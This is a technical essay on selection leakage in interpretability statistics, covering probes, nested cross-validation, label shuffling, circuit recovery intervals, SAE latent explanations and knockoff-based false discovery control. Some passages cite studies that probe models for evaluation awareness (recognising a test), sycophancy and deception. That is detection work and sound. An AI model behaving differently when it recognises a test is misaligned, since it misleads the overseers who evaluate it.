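*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows how to fit a direction when inputs greatly outnumber prompts. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 100 requests that mildly conflicted with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 and answered the other 58. He wanted to know whether the model's activations just before it responded could predict which it would do. Each prompt supplied 8,192 activations at every fourth layer.

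He points out that such a probe fits its training data perfectly with or without a real signal. He therefore scored it by five-fold cross-validation and used a second, inner loop to choose how strongly to shrink the weights. He also shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated the whole procedure for each shuffle. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, which is 0.5 for guessing. It rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.83–0.87 across layers 36 to 76. From layer 16 onwards, it was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffled sets.

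The inner loop did not choose the layer, so the peak of 0.866 is still the best of about 20 scores. The 11 layers from 36 to 76 perform so similarly that luck probably adds only two or three percentage points to it. The range from 0.83 to 0.87 is a fairer summary than the peak.

The shuffles also test one layer at a time. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, and correcting for 20 layers by multiplying it by 20 gives 0.1. A direct test of the peak would record the best layer's score in each shuffle, as Brzezinka did. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does the same with 29 layers, because the best of them "looks good by chance". Jalal-Kamali's peak would almost certainly pass this test, since it is several standard deviations above 0.5.

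He also checked whether the probe was merely detecting ambiguous requests. A probe on a much smaller model, which had not written any of the responses, reached an accuracy of 0.72. About 14 points of the probe's accuracy on the larger model therefore go beyond what a probe could learn about the prompt from the smaller model's activations.

The best layer's score is harder to interpret when most layers are near chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probes 20 models for signs that they can recognise a test. The best layer's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, while the average over all layers was mostly close to 0.5. The paper takes a large gap between the two as a sign that the information sits in particular layers. That may be right, but with 20 prompts per class, the best of 25 independent layers with no signal would typically reach 0.68. One of the models has 25 layers,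 and its best AUC was 0.675. With 200 prompts per class, the best of 25 such no-signal layers would typically reach only about 0.56.

### Choosing among types of probe

Choosing among a few probe types usually inflates the score less than choosing among layers, because there are fewer candidates. Bajwa and Poesio compared five probe types on each evaluation set. The probes used one of two ways to fit a direction, and either used only the last token, averaged over all tokens, or learned which tokens matter. The smallest set had 54 examples, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on it. If those four were equally good, picking the highest scorer would inflate the score by only about 0.01, but their ranking would mean very little.

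Some differences between token positions were too large to be luck. For high-stakes conversations, averaging over the tokens gave an AUC of 0.774, compared with at most 0.687 for the last token. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, with an AUC of 0.879. The sycophantic and honest replies follow the same template and differ mainly in their final words, so averaging dilutes the difference. The position that works best for one behaviour can therefore be the wrong choice for another.

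*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reuses data in a milder way. It compares several probes at their best layers on one data set, and chooses one that also did well on other data sets. It then cites that probe's AUC of 0.816 on the first data set as further validation. This is not independent confirmation, because the same data set was used to choose the probe. However, a random control probe scored only 0.517, and the choice of layer can't explain so large a gap on its own unless the data set is very small.

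### Near-copies on both sides of the split

A score can be wrong even when every choice uses only training data, if the test set contains near-copies of training examples. Yen's dataset had two versions of each question, one with a passage that contradicted the model's memory and one with a passage that did not. A random split by row often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. With that split, the probe's held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below guessing. When Yen kept both versions of each question in the same set, accuracy was 0.56.

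The accuracy fell below 0.5 because the two versions have nearly the same activations but opposite labels. A flexible probe learns the label of the training version and wrongly gives the test version the same label. If the split reserves a fifth of the rows for testing, about 80% of test rows have their partner in the training set. A probe that always copied the partner's label would get all of those wrong and half of the others right, for an accuracy of 10%.

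Aiersilan's data also pair a true and a false answer to the same question, and the paper describes a split by class, not by question, so one answer could be in the training data and the other in the test data. Any such leakage would tend to lower his scores, mostly at layers where the two answers have similar representations.

Near-copies with the same label have the opposite effect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) used a control probe to tell apart two copies of a model that had received extra training on different random data. The probe's AUC was suspiciously close to 1. Zolfaghari found identical or nearly identical activation vectors in both the training and test folds, so the probe could classify those test vectors by memorising their training copies. But the AUC was still 0.99 to 1.00 when such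 duplicates were kept in the same fold. The duplicates were a real fault, but the high score came from the strong trace that the extra training had left in the activations.

Unlike selection leakage, near-copies can distort a score even if the researcher fixed the layer and the type of probe in advance, because the training examples contain information about the test cases. Repeating the selection inside every fold does not help, because it leaves the copies in the training data. To prevent this, researchers can split the data by question, pair or cluster of duplicates, as Bajwa and Poesio did when they chose their layers. If the signal is genuine, this can lower the score only slightly. When Zolfaghari grouped the examples by question for her main probes, the AUC fell by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at most.

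## Do steering, ablation, circuits and written explanations escape the problem?

Intervening on a model does not prevent selection leakage. A researcher who ablates a thousand latents on some prompts, picks the one with the largest effect and reports that effect on the same prompts is still following the naive order, but selecting by intervention instead of correlation. The same problem arises when a researcher picks a steering strength, a circuit or a written explanation because it scores best on the examples later used to test it. Testing on new prompts gives a fair score in all these cases, but that score may still not support the claim researchers base on it.

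### Picking the largest effect

If ablating a latent makes the right answer less likely on a prompt, the latent was helping to produce that answer on that prompt, which a correlation alone can't show. But researchers usually want the average effect over prompts they haven't tried, and effects vary from prompt to prompt.

Suppose 1,000 latents all have a true average effect of zero, and each latent's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of s. Averaged over 25 prompts, one latent's effect has a standard deviation of s/5. The largest of the 1,000 averages will be about 3.24 × s/5, or 0.65s, although the same latent would average zero on new prompts. With 2,500 prompts, this spurious effect shrinks to 0.065s. Real searches are partly protected from this error because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. However, if a latent fires on only one of the 25 prompts,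 its whole average can come from that prompt.

Steering also requires choosing how strongly to steer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, kept this choice separate from scoring. They steered with latents from 90 SAEs and tried six strengths for each latent on ten instructions, using five instructions to pick the strength and the other five to score it. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the steering score combined the three ratings.

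Without the split, the scores could have been much too high. Suppose the six strengths work equally well, and scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over five instructions then has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the best of six such averages will be, on average, about 0.28 too high on a scale that ends at 2. Averaging over a hundred latents would not remove this bias, because each latent gets its own best strength. The real bias would be smaller, since an easy instruction raises the scores of all six strengths together.

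A later step in the same study is less clearly protected from leakage. Wang and colleagues proposed choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token, and reported steering scores 52.5% higher than with an earlier rule. They sorted the latents into tiers by this measure, tested the tiers, and kept the best one for each SAE. If they scored the chosen tier on the same instructions they used to pick it, some of the reported gain is due to chance.

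### Intervals that allow for watching and searching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. A common test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the small language model GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a corrupted version of the prompt and copy in the circuit's activations from the original. The recovery score is

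recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted),

where each term measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" in that run. A score of 0 means that the circuit restored none of the preference, and 1 means that it restored all of it.

Researchers often watch such scores come in and stop when the result looks settled. An ordinary 95% interval does not allow for this. If someone checks it at ten evenly spaced points, it will exclude the true value at least once about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n tests is

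average score ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)).

After 2,000 tests with δ = 0.05, the margin of error is ±0.07, compared with ±0.03 if the researcher had fixed the number of tests in advance and looked at the results only once.

A second version of the interval is usually much narrower. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the average score differs from some value m. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty. The 95% interval therefore contains every m for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. When scores vary little, the interval excludes wrong values of m quickly. On GPT-2's circuits, it was about ±0.005 after 2,000 tests. For a circuit of 13 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), 357 tests were enough to show that recovery was at least 0.95.

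The method also lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures while the evaluation runs. They draw some interventions from the original distribution and the rest from a targeted one, then weight each score by

weight = original probability / actual sampling probability.

This way, the average still estimates the original quantity. If 30% of the draws are targeted, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. But targeting did not make it quicker to confirm a good score. In one comparison, sampling guided by past failures needed a median of 3,800 tests, while ordinary sampling needed 1,217.

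None of this corrects for choosing what to test. Asiaee warns that the intervals are too optimistic if a researcher scans K components or circuits and reports the best one. A simple remedy is to divide δ by K. With the wider kind of interval and 2,000 tests, this widens ±0.070 only to ±0.078 for GPT-2's 144 attention heads and to ±0.085 for 16,384 latents. But a circuit search can end at any subset of the model's connections. Even 1,000 connections have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and correcting for all of them would widen the interval to ±0.42. Testing the chosen circuit on fresh prompts would widen it far less.

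A valid interval also applies only to the interventions the researcher sampled. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, swapping internal values between images. The two versions gave the same answer in 98% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. More than one explanation may also get a good score. On the Mary-and-John task, five circuits with 3 to 13 heads all passed the 0.95 threshold.

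### One behaviour, many circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a circuit depends on choices about which competent analysts could reasonably differ. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such evidence is of little use if a second analyst would reach a different conclusion. Mahale again used the smallest GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task, and varied seven choices, including the search method, the ablation method, the metric, the circuit-size threshold and the sample of prompts. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

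The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One search method crashed, which left 15,840, and 8,279 of these produced no circuit under the rule for choosing its size. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short claim about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is. Two combinations drawn at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41%) was that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it is small and mainly in the late layers.

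| What the two analysts have in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same way of ablating | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Claims mention only the layers | 57.3% |
| Claims mention only the layers, and circuits are the same size | 27.1% |

This disagreement is different from selection leakage. An analyst who tried many combinations and reported the best-scoring circuit would be choosing among finished models, and the score would be too high. Mahale did not measure that inflation, but did show how many options such an analyst would have and that held-out prompts would not settle which claim is right. Two analysts with the same sample of prompts disagreed almost as often as two with different samples.

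The circuits themselves also differed. A typical pair shared only 4% of the connections found in either circuit. Any two circuits agreed on whether a prompt's answer was right in about 60% of cases, but chance would produce almost all of that agreement given their accuracies. Even so, claims about the circuits found by the search were more consistent than claims about random circuits. Among circuits of the same size, claims that included size differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits.

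The exact percentages depend on which combinations were kept. One of the four metrics accounted for 52% of the circuits, because the size rule rejected most combinations that used the other three. The study covers only one small model and one task, so disagreement could be higher or lower elsewhere. The most useful finding is probably that holding circuit size fixed reduced disagreement more than agreeing on any one of the seven choices.

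### Scoring explanations on unseen text

A written explanation of a latent is also chosen to fit data. Usually a language model writes it from excerpts that activate the latent, as in the study of headlines and speeches by Movva and colleagues. If a latent responds to deadlines, but most of the excerpts come from football reports, the model may write "deadlines in football transfers". That description fits the excerpts but misses deadlines in tax returns. An explanation that just quoted the excerpts would identify all of them, but it wouldn't help predict whether new text activates the latent.

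Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, used separate excerpts to write and test descriptions of latents when they evaluated a new way of training SAEs. They sampled 128 latents from each SAE. For each latent, one language model wrote a description from 15 text samples. A separate model used that description to predict whether the latent would activate on 15 samples that the first model had not seen. The second model's predictions matched those of human judges 97.3% of the time.

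This design gives a fair average for an SAE but a rough score for any one latent. If a description's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 15 samples has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, while the average over 128 such latents has a standard error of 0.7 points. About 26 of the 128 would score 15 out of 15 by luck, so a researcher who picked those would report 100% accuracy for explanations that are 90% accurate.

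The best scores often fail to repeat when latents are scored again on different text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents in each of their experiments, using four scoring methods and different random draws of excerpts. Average scores were mostly stable across draws, but for three of the four methods, the top 10 or 20 latents on one draw overlapped with the top latents on another about as much as expected by chance. Two random lists of 10 from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average.

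One of those methods closely resembles the test that Jin and colleagues used. On the smaller of two language models, only 18% of the variation in its scores came from lasting differences between latents. A latent that scores 0.20 above average on one draw of test excerpts should therefore score only about 0.04 above average on the next. Reporting the ten best-explained latents with the scores used to select them is selection leakage, even if the explainer never saw the test excerpts.

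Which excerpts are drawn can also hide real differences between SAEs or create apparent ones. For one scoring method, van der Ben and colleagues attributed 59% of the variation in scores to which excerpts were drawn and less than 7% to the type of SAE. They treat these shares as approximate because they did not test every combination of conditions.

A good explanation is also only weak evidence that a latent is useful for steering. Across their 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 between explanation scores and steering scores, which means that the SAE with the better explanations also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when they considered only latents chosen for their strong effect on the model's next-token confidence.

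### When a fair score does not support the causal claim

Researchers often find a latent through its association with a behaviour and then try to change the behaviour by intervening on the latent. Held-out prompts can confirm the association without showing that the intervention will work. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a minimal example in which two activations, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every natural prompt, but the model's output depends only on x₂. A probe on x₁ predicts the output perfectly, even on held-out natural prompts, but changing x₁ alone does not change the output.

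Gradients give a better prediction because they come from the model's own computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes, and one backward pass through the model calculates all of them for a prompt. The predicted effect of an intervention is

predicted effect = average over prompts of Σ (change made to each activation × its gradient).

A probe gives a rival prediction by multiplying the slope relating the output to the latent across prompts by the change that the intervention makes to the latent. The researchers compared both predictions with the actual effects of ablation. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and ran the interventions on another 1,755, using four models and tasks such as arithmetic and naming a country's language. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability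 of the right answer.

| Model | Gradient correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes did worse than a coin toss would, partly because of how they were scored. They read only the last token, so they predicted no change for the many latents that fire only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. The researchers also fitted the probes within groups of 3 to 11 prompts with the same task, answer and length, so the slopes must have been noisy. However, their checks for sampling noise supported the same conclusion, and probes that averaged over all tokens still overstated the effects.

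The difference also matters for choosing latents. In a separate test, the researchers chose up to ten latents for each task on training prompts and ablated them together on held-out prompts. Latents chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation or probe slope, for every model and task. They also had larger effects than latents chosen by a more elaborate measure of association in three of the four models. But a gradient describes small changes, and when the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most latents.

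One example in the paper uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the association measure ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap between association rank and ablation effect but doesn't show how large that gap usually is.

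*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a result more favourable to association. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small Pythia language models. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% to give each latent a meaning, and 20% to test that meaning by ablation. A latent's meaning was the next token most over-represented when the latent fired, relative to that token's overall frequency. They took the 150 latents with the strongest over-representation from each SAE.

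If a latent really contributes to predicting its token, ablating it should hurt predictions of that token more than predictions of others. The test statistic was

S = (increase in loss on the token − increase in loss elsewhere) / standard error,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The researchers counted a latent as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on its token rose. Ablation supported 45% of the enriched latents, but only 0.5% of control latents that fired about as often and as strongly but had other meanings.

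Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the latents failed the test. Their enrichment may have been partly luck, since the researchers kept only the highest ratios, and a rare token can reach a very high ratio on a few occurrences. Consistent with this, they could not test 191 of the 600 selected latents because the token was too rare in the last fifth of the data.

The ablation test may also miss real effects, so failing it does not show that a latent has no causal role. The researchers checked the test by ablating directions they had built to influence the token in question. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and it supported 40% of the enriched latents and none of the controls. In the larger model, the check often gave the wrong result, so the figures for that model are harder to interpret. When the researchers switched latents on where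 they were normally inactive, instead of ablating them, the share with support rose to 65%.

### When a partly random SAE scores almost as well

A score can also be accurate on new prompts and still be weak evidence of what an SAE has learned, because a much weaker method can match it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping part of each SAE random and training the rest normally. One version fixed every latent's direction at a random starting value. Another fixed the weights that determine when each latent fires. A milder version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. The headline results were close to those of normally trained SAEs.

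| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row shows that an intervention test can also fail to distinguish the two kinds of SAE. However, the mild version generally came closest to full training, and its directions can still be partly learned. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With fully random directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs, although the probing score was sometimes just as high.

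Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably match a concept by chance. Unlike a lucky result from a small sample, such a match can persist on new prompts, because even an arbitrary direction picks up part of a real difference between the classes, as Yen's random directions did.

A rough calculation shows how accurate such a direction can be. Suppose the activations have 100 independent dimensions, and the averages of the two classes lie three standard deviations apart. The best possible direction would classify 93% of new prompts correctly. The best of 73,728 random directions, the number of latents in one of these SAEs, would get about 74% right. Comparing against random directions can reveal that a direction like this is no better than random, but testing it on held-out prompts cannot, because 74% is its true accuracy.

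Tests on artificial data show that an SAE can explain most of the variation in activations while missing most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. If a new SAE clearly beat the partly random versions, that would be better evidence that it had learned the model's own features.

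## How should selection and testing be arranged?

Every step that uses the outcomes belongs inside the training part of each fold. That includes ranking predictors, deciding how many to keep, tuning settings, choosing a layer, dropping cases that fit badly and calculating new predictors from the labels. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes software for finding leakage, includes an example of leakage from a calculated predictor. Korkmaz simulated 40 people measured three times each and split them correctly, keeping each person's measurements in the same fold. With predictors that were mostly noise, the AUC was 0.54. He then added each person's average outcome as a predictor. Because he calculated it before the split, it included the test labels, and the AUC rose to 0.92.

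### Why the winning score is too good

Researchers who choose predictors properly can still go wrong by reporting the score they used to select the model. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated data sets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random features. One of their classifiers assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average profile, after shrinking both averages towards the overall average. They tried many amounts of shrinkage and kept the one with the lowest ten-fold cross-validated error. That lowest error averaged 37.8%, although the true error was 50%, and it was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets. For a support vector machine, the lowest error averaged 41.7%, even though they selected its three features again in every cross-validation round.

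Nested cross-validation, holding out one sample at a time, gave an average error of 54.2% for the first classifier. On random data the true error is 50% for any number of training samples, so Varma and Simon's explanation for the excess, training on 39 samples instead of 40, is unlikely. A likelier cause is that removing a sample leaves 19 in its own class and 20 in the other. The average of the 19 is slightly noisier, so it tends to lie farther from the held-out sample.

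Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found a smaller bias on 13 ordinary benchmark data sets, using a classifier with only two settings to tune. On every data set, tuning once on all the data made the error look lower than tuning inside each fold did, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on breast cancer data, where three rival classifiers, all tuned properly, differed by only 0.22 points, so a bias that seems small can decide which method looks best.

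They also tested the common shortcut of tuning on the first five of 100 random splits and using the median settings for all 100. With proper tuning, the three classifiers did not differ significantly. When only one of them used the shortcut, it appeared significantly better than the others. Using the shortcut for all three would not make the comparison fair, because it helps most where tuning is least reliable.

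Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. In simulations with 64 training cases, the average cross-validated error fell throughout the search for better settings, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation treats tuning as part of building the model. The following version selects predictors and tunes settings together.

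1. Divide the cases at random into ten outer folds, keeping related cases together.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining cases into ten inner folds.
4. For each candidate setting and each inner fold, select predictors and fit a model on the other nine inner folds, then predict the inner fold left out.
5. Choose the setting with the lowest average error in step 4.
6. Using that setting, select predictors and fit a model again on all the cases outside the outer fold.
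7. Predict the outer fold and record the errors.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for every outer fold. The average of the errors recorded in step 7 is the score to report.
9. To build the final model, run steps 3 to 6 on all the cases.

The "setting" in step 4 can be the number of predictors, the amount of shrinkage, the layer or the type of classifier.

McLachlan and colleagues write out what each kind of cross-validation uses to predict case i. In simplified notation, T is the full data, T₋ᵢ is the data without case i, s(T, d) is the list of the d best predictors in T, and d(T) is the number of predictors that cross-validation on T prefers. All three versions fit the model to T₋ᵢ, but they use different lists of predictors:

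- naive: s(T, d)
- proper, with the number of predictors fixed: s(T₋ᵢ, d)
- nested: s(T₋ᵢ, d(T₋ᵢ))

For the 78 breast cancers described earlier, switching from the second list to the third raised the estimated error by eight percentage points. In a larger set of 240 patients with known outcomes, the same switch raised the lowest error only from 26% to 28%.

Papers use "external" cross-validation in opposite senses, so readers should check which one is meant. McLachlan and colleagues use the term for the correct procedure, repeating selection inside each fold, while Cawley and Talbot use it for the mistake of tuning once, outside the folds.

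### Repeating the splits

The result of a single run of nested cross-validation depends on how the cases were split into folds. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, therefore ran the whole procedure 50 times with different splits and reported the lowest, highest and mean errors. They also repeated the inner cross-validation 50 times for each outer training set. With ten folds in each loop, this means 250,000 fits for every candidate setting. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repeats as generally accepted practice, which requires less computation.

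Repeating cross-validation with reshuffled folds averages out the variation from how the cases are split, but not from which cases were sampled. If a model's true error is 30%, an estimate from 50 cases has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, however many times the researcher reshuffles the folds. The range from lowest to highest error across repeats is therefore not a confidence interval for the error on new cases, and it can be narrow even when the 50 cases are unusual.

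Small samples also leave fewer cases for training. Nested cross-validation with ten outer folds trains on 90% of the cases, so it usually makes the final model look slightly worse than it is. Baumann and Baumann point out that a single test set has to be larger to give the same precision, and their simulations, described earlier, favoured nested cross-validation. Vabalas and colleagues found that both methods stayed at chance on pure noise at every sample size, so the choice between them depends on precision rather than leakage.

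### A procedure or a named latent

Cross-validation scores a model-building procedure, not a particular list of predictors. *Estimating misclassification error* says that using cross-validation to estimate the error of one trained classifier "should not be attempted". A chemist who wants to predict toxicity can accept this limit, because the final model comes from the same procedure and it doesn't matter to the user if different folds selected different descriptors.

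If different folds select different latents, that matters to a researcher who claims that one particular latent represents deception. Suppose that ten-fold cross-validation picks latent A in six folds, B in three and C in one, and that their average AUCs on the held-out folds are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The overall average of 0.85 is a fair score for the search, but not for any one latent. The researcher cannot report 0.90 for A either, because the six folds that tested A also helped to choose it in other rounds, and the claim is about A only because A was picked most often.

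The researcher has to choose the latent first, then test it once on examples that played no part in the choice. Before that test, the folds are still useful for checking how stable the choice is. If selection yields the same latent in nearly every fold, the choice does not depend much on which prompts the researcher happened to write. McLachlan and colleagues similarly suggest using agreement between folds to identify potential marker genes.

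Boulesteix and Strobl also discuss using an outer loop that treats the classification method as one more setting. The score would then average over different methods, making it hard to interpret, and the procedure would require a lot of computation. They wanted more research before recommending it as a standard solution.

### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can find out what a pipeline reports when there is nothing to find by shuffling the labels and running it again. As Kubinyi's test on the Selwood data showed, the whole pipeline has to run again, including selection and tuning. After B shuffles,

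p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B).

*Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) did this with 200 shuffles of its full nested cross-validation.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) shows that this also matters for directions in a language model. The study looks for a direction in the activations that orders 75 social roles across five levels, from individual to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the study shuffled the labels but kept the direction fixed, and weaker when it rebuilt the direction after each shuffle, because a direction built from shuffled labels also partly fits those labels. The paper therefore does not describe all its tests as significant.

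*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tests a search over latents the same way Brzezinka tests layers. It compares the largest difference under the real labels to the largest difference in each shuffle of the labels, whichever latent produces it.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two tests. The first draws random directions that match the spread of the model's activations, to check whether any typical direction would have the same effect. The second refits on shuffled labels, to check whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the real labels. The paper calls the second test stricter and found that only the second separated real effects from spurious ones.

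The shuffle must also preserve how the examples are related. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), each item has one of four labels and belongs to a group built on the same scenario. Each of the 1,000 shuffles relabels a whole group in the same way, so items in the group that shared a label still share one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps labels within matched pairs, and records a result as untestable if either the selection or the evaluation set has fewer than eight independent pairs. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements of the labels, while eight allow 256.

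Shuffling the labels tests whether a score beats chance, but does not correct the score for selection leakage. If a naive pipeline gets an AUC of 0.97 with the real labels and averages 0.90 with shuffled ones, the latents probably carry some information, but the true AUC could be 0.65 or 0.85. Shuffling also cannot detect confounders such as text length.

### Controlling false discoveries

Researchers who want a list of relevant latents rather than the single best latent can aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that has no real relation to the outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without the labels, so it adds no information about the labels.

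The study fits a lasso-type classifier to the real latents and their knockoffs together, and calculates

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

For an irrelevant latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W above t. The method takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

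where q is the permitted false discovery rate, and keeps every latent with W of at least t.

The study used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-70M. It first narrowed the latents to the 512 with the highest average activation, without using the labels. With q = 0.1, it kept 129 of these, which means that at most 11 of the 512 had a W at or below minus the threshold.

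The guarantee depends on drawing the knockoffs from the right distribution. The study drew them as if the latents followed a joint normal distribution, but SAE latents are zero on many inputs and never negative. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A normal knockoff of that latent is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the classifier could distinguish it from the original without using the labels. The abstract acknowledges the normal approximation, but the paper later claims to make "no assumptions about feature independence or normality". The actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. Researchers could check this by generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting how many others the method keeps.

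The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the study, so the share of errors among these 129 latents could be higher. The other 383 latents may not all be noise, although the paper suggests they are. The method can miss weak latents and may reject a latent that duplicates another's information. The paper reports accuracy only on the training sentences, where it was 77.4%. Knockoffs help a researcher decide which latents to keep, but measuring how well those latents predict still requires held-out data.

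### Correcting the winner's score

Selective inference is meant to correct the winner's score without new data, by calculating how high the score would tend to be given that it was the highest. Suppose the best latent has a measured AUC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03, and that the scores are independent and roughly normal. An ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.75. If the runner-up scored 0.65, the corrected limit is still 0.75, because the winner would have won without luck. If the runner-up scored 0.79, the corrected limit falls to about 0.53. A lucky latent would be expected to win narrowly, so a narrow win is weak evidence of how good the latent really is.

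Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments that test treatments against each other and deploy the best, and compared several ways to correct bias in the winner's score. No correction was best in every case, and leaving the score uncorrected worked best when one treatment was much better than the other. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting removed the most bias. Cross-fitting picks the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the scores. Corrections can also make the score more variable, so a less biased score can still be less accurate.

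These simulations involved far fewer candidates than a search through an SAE's latents. Selective inference also requires a mathematically defined selection rule, so it cannot correct for a researcher who read through the top 50 latents and chose the one with the most convincing examples.

Data thinning splits each measurement rather than the cases. Suppose an outcome y has normal noise with a known variance σ². The researcher draws a random number z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance, and forms y + z and y − z. The noise in the two versions is independent because the covariance is σ² − σ² = 0. The researcher can therefore choose predictors using one version and test them on the same cases using the other, though each version has twice the noise variance of the original. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, assigning each counted item to one of two groups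 by coin toss gives two independent counts.

This could suit gene counts or repeated laboratory assays if the assumptions about noise are right, but it does not suit most searches for latents. A model computes the same activations each time it reads a given prompt, so there is no measurement noise to split, and nobody can divide a single yes-or-no label into two informative, independent halves. If the outcome is how often a model deceives in 20 sampled answers, a researcher could use ten answers for selection and ten for testing. But both halves would come from the same prompts, so the result would not show whether the latent works on new prompts.

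### Using a test set more than once

A test set gradually becomes a selection set if researchers keep consulting it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases with 10,000 predictors unrelated to the label. The analyst kept predictors whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A classifier built on 500 of the kept predictors scored over 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

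About 5% of null predictors, or 504, pass both tests by chance. Those that pass lie about 1.5 standard deviations from zero in the test set on average. Adding up 500 of them gives an expected accuracy of 63% even with 10,000 test cases, so a test set of that size does not protect against this kind of reuse.

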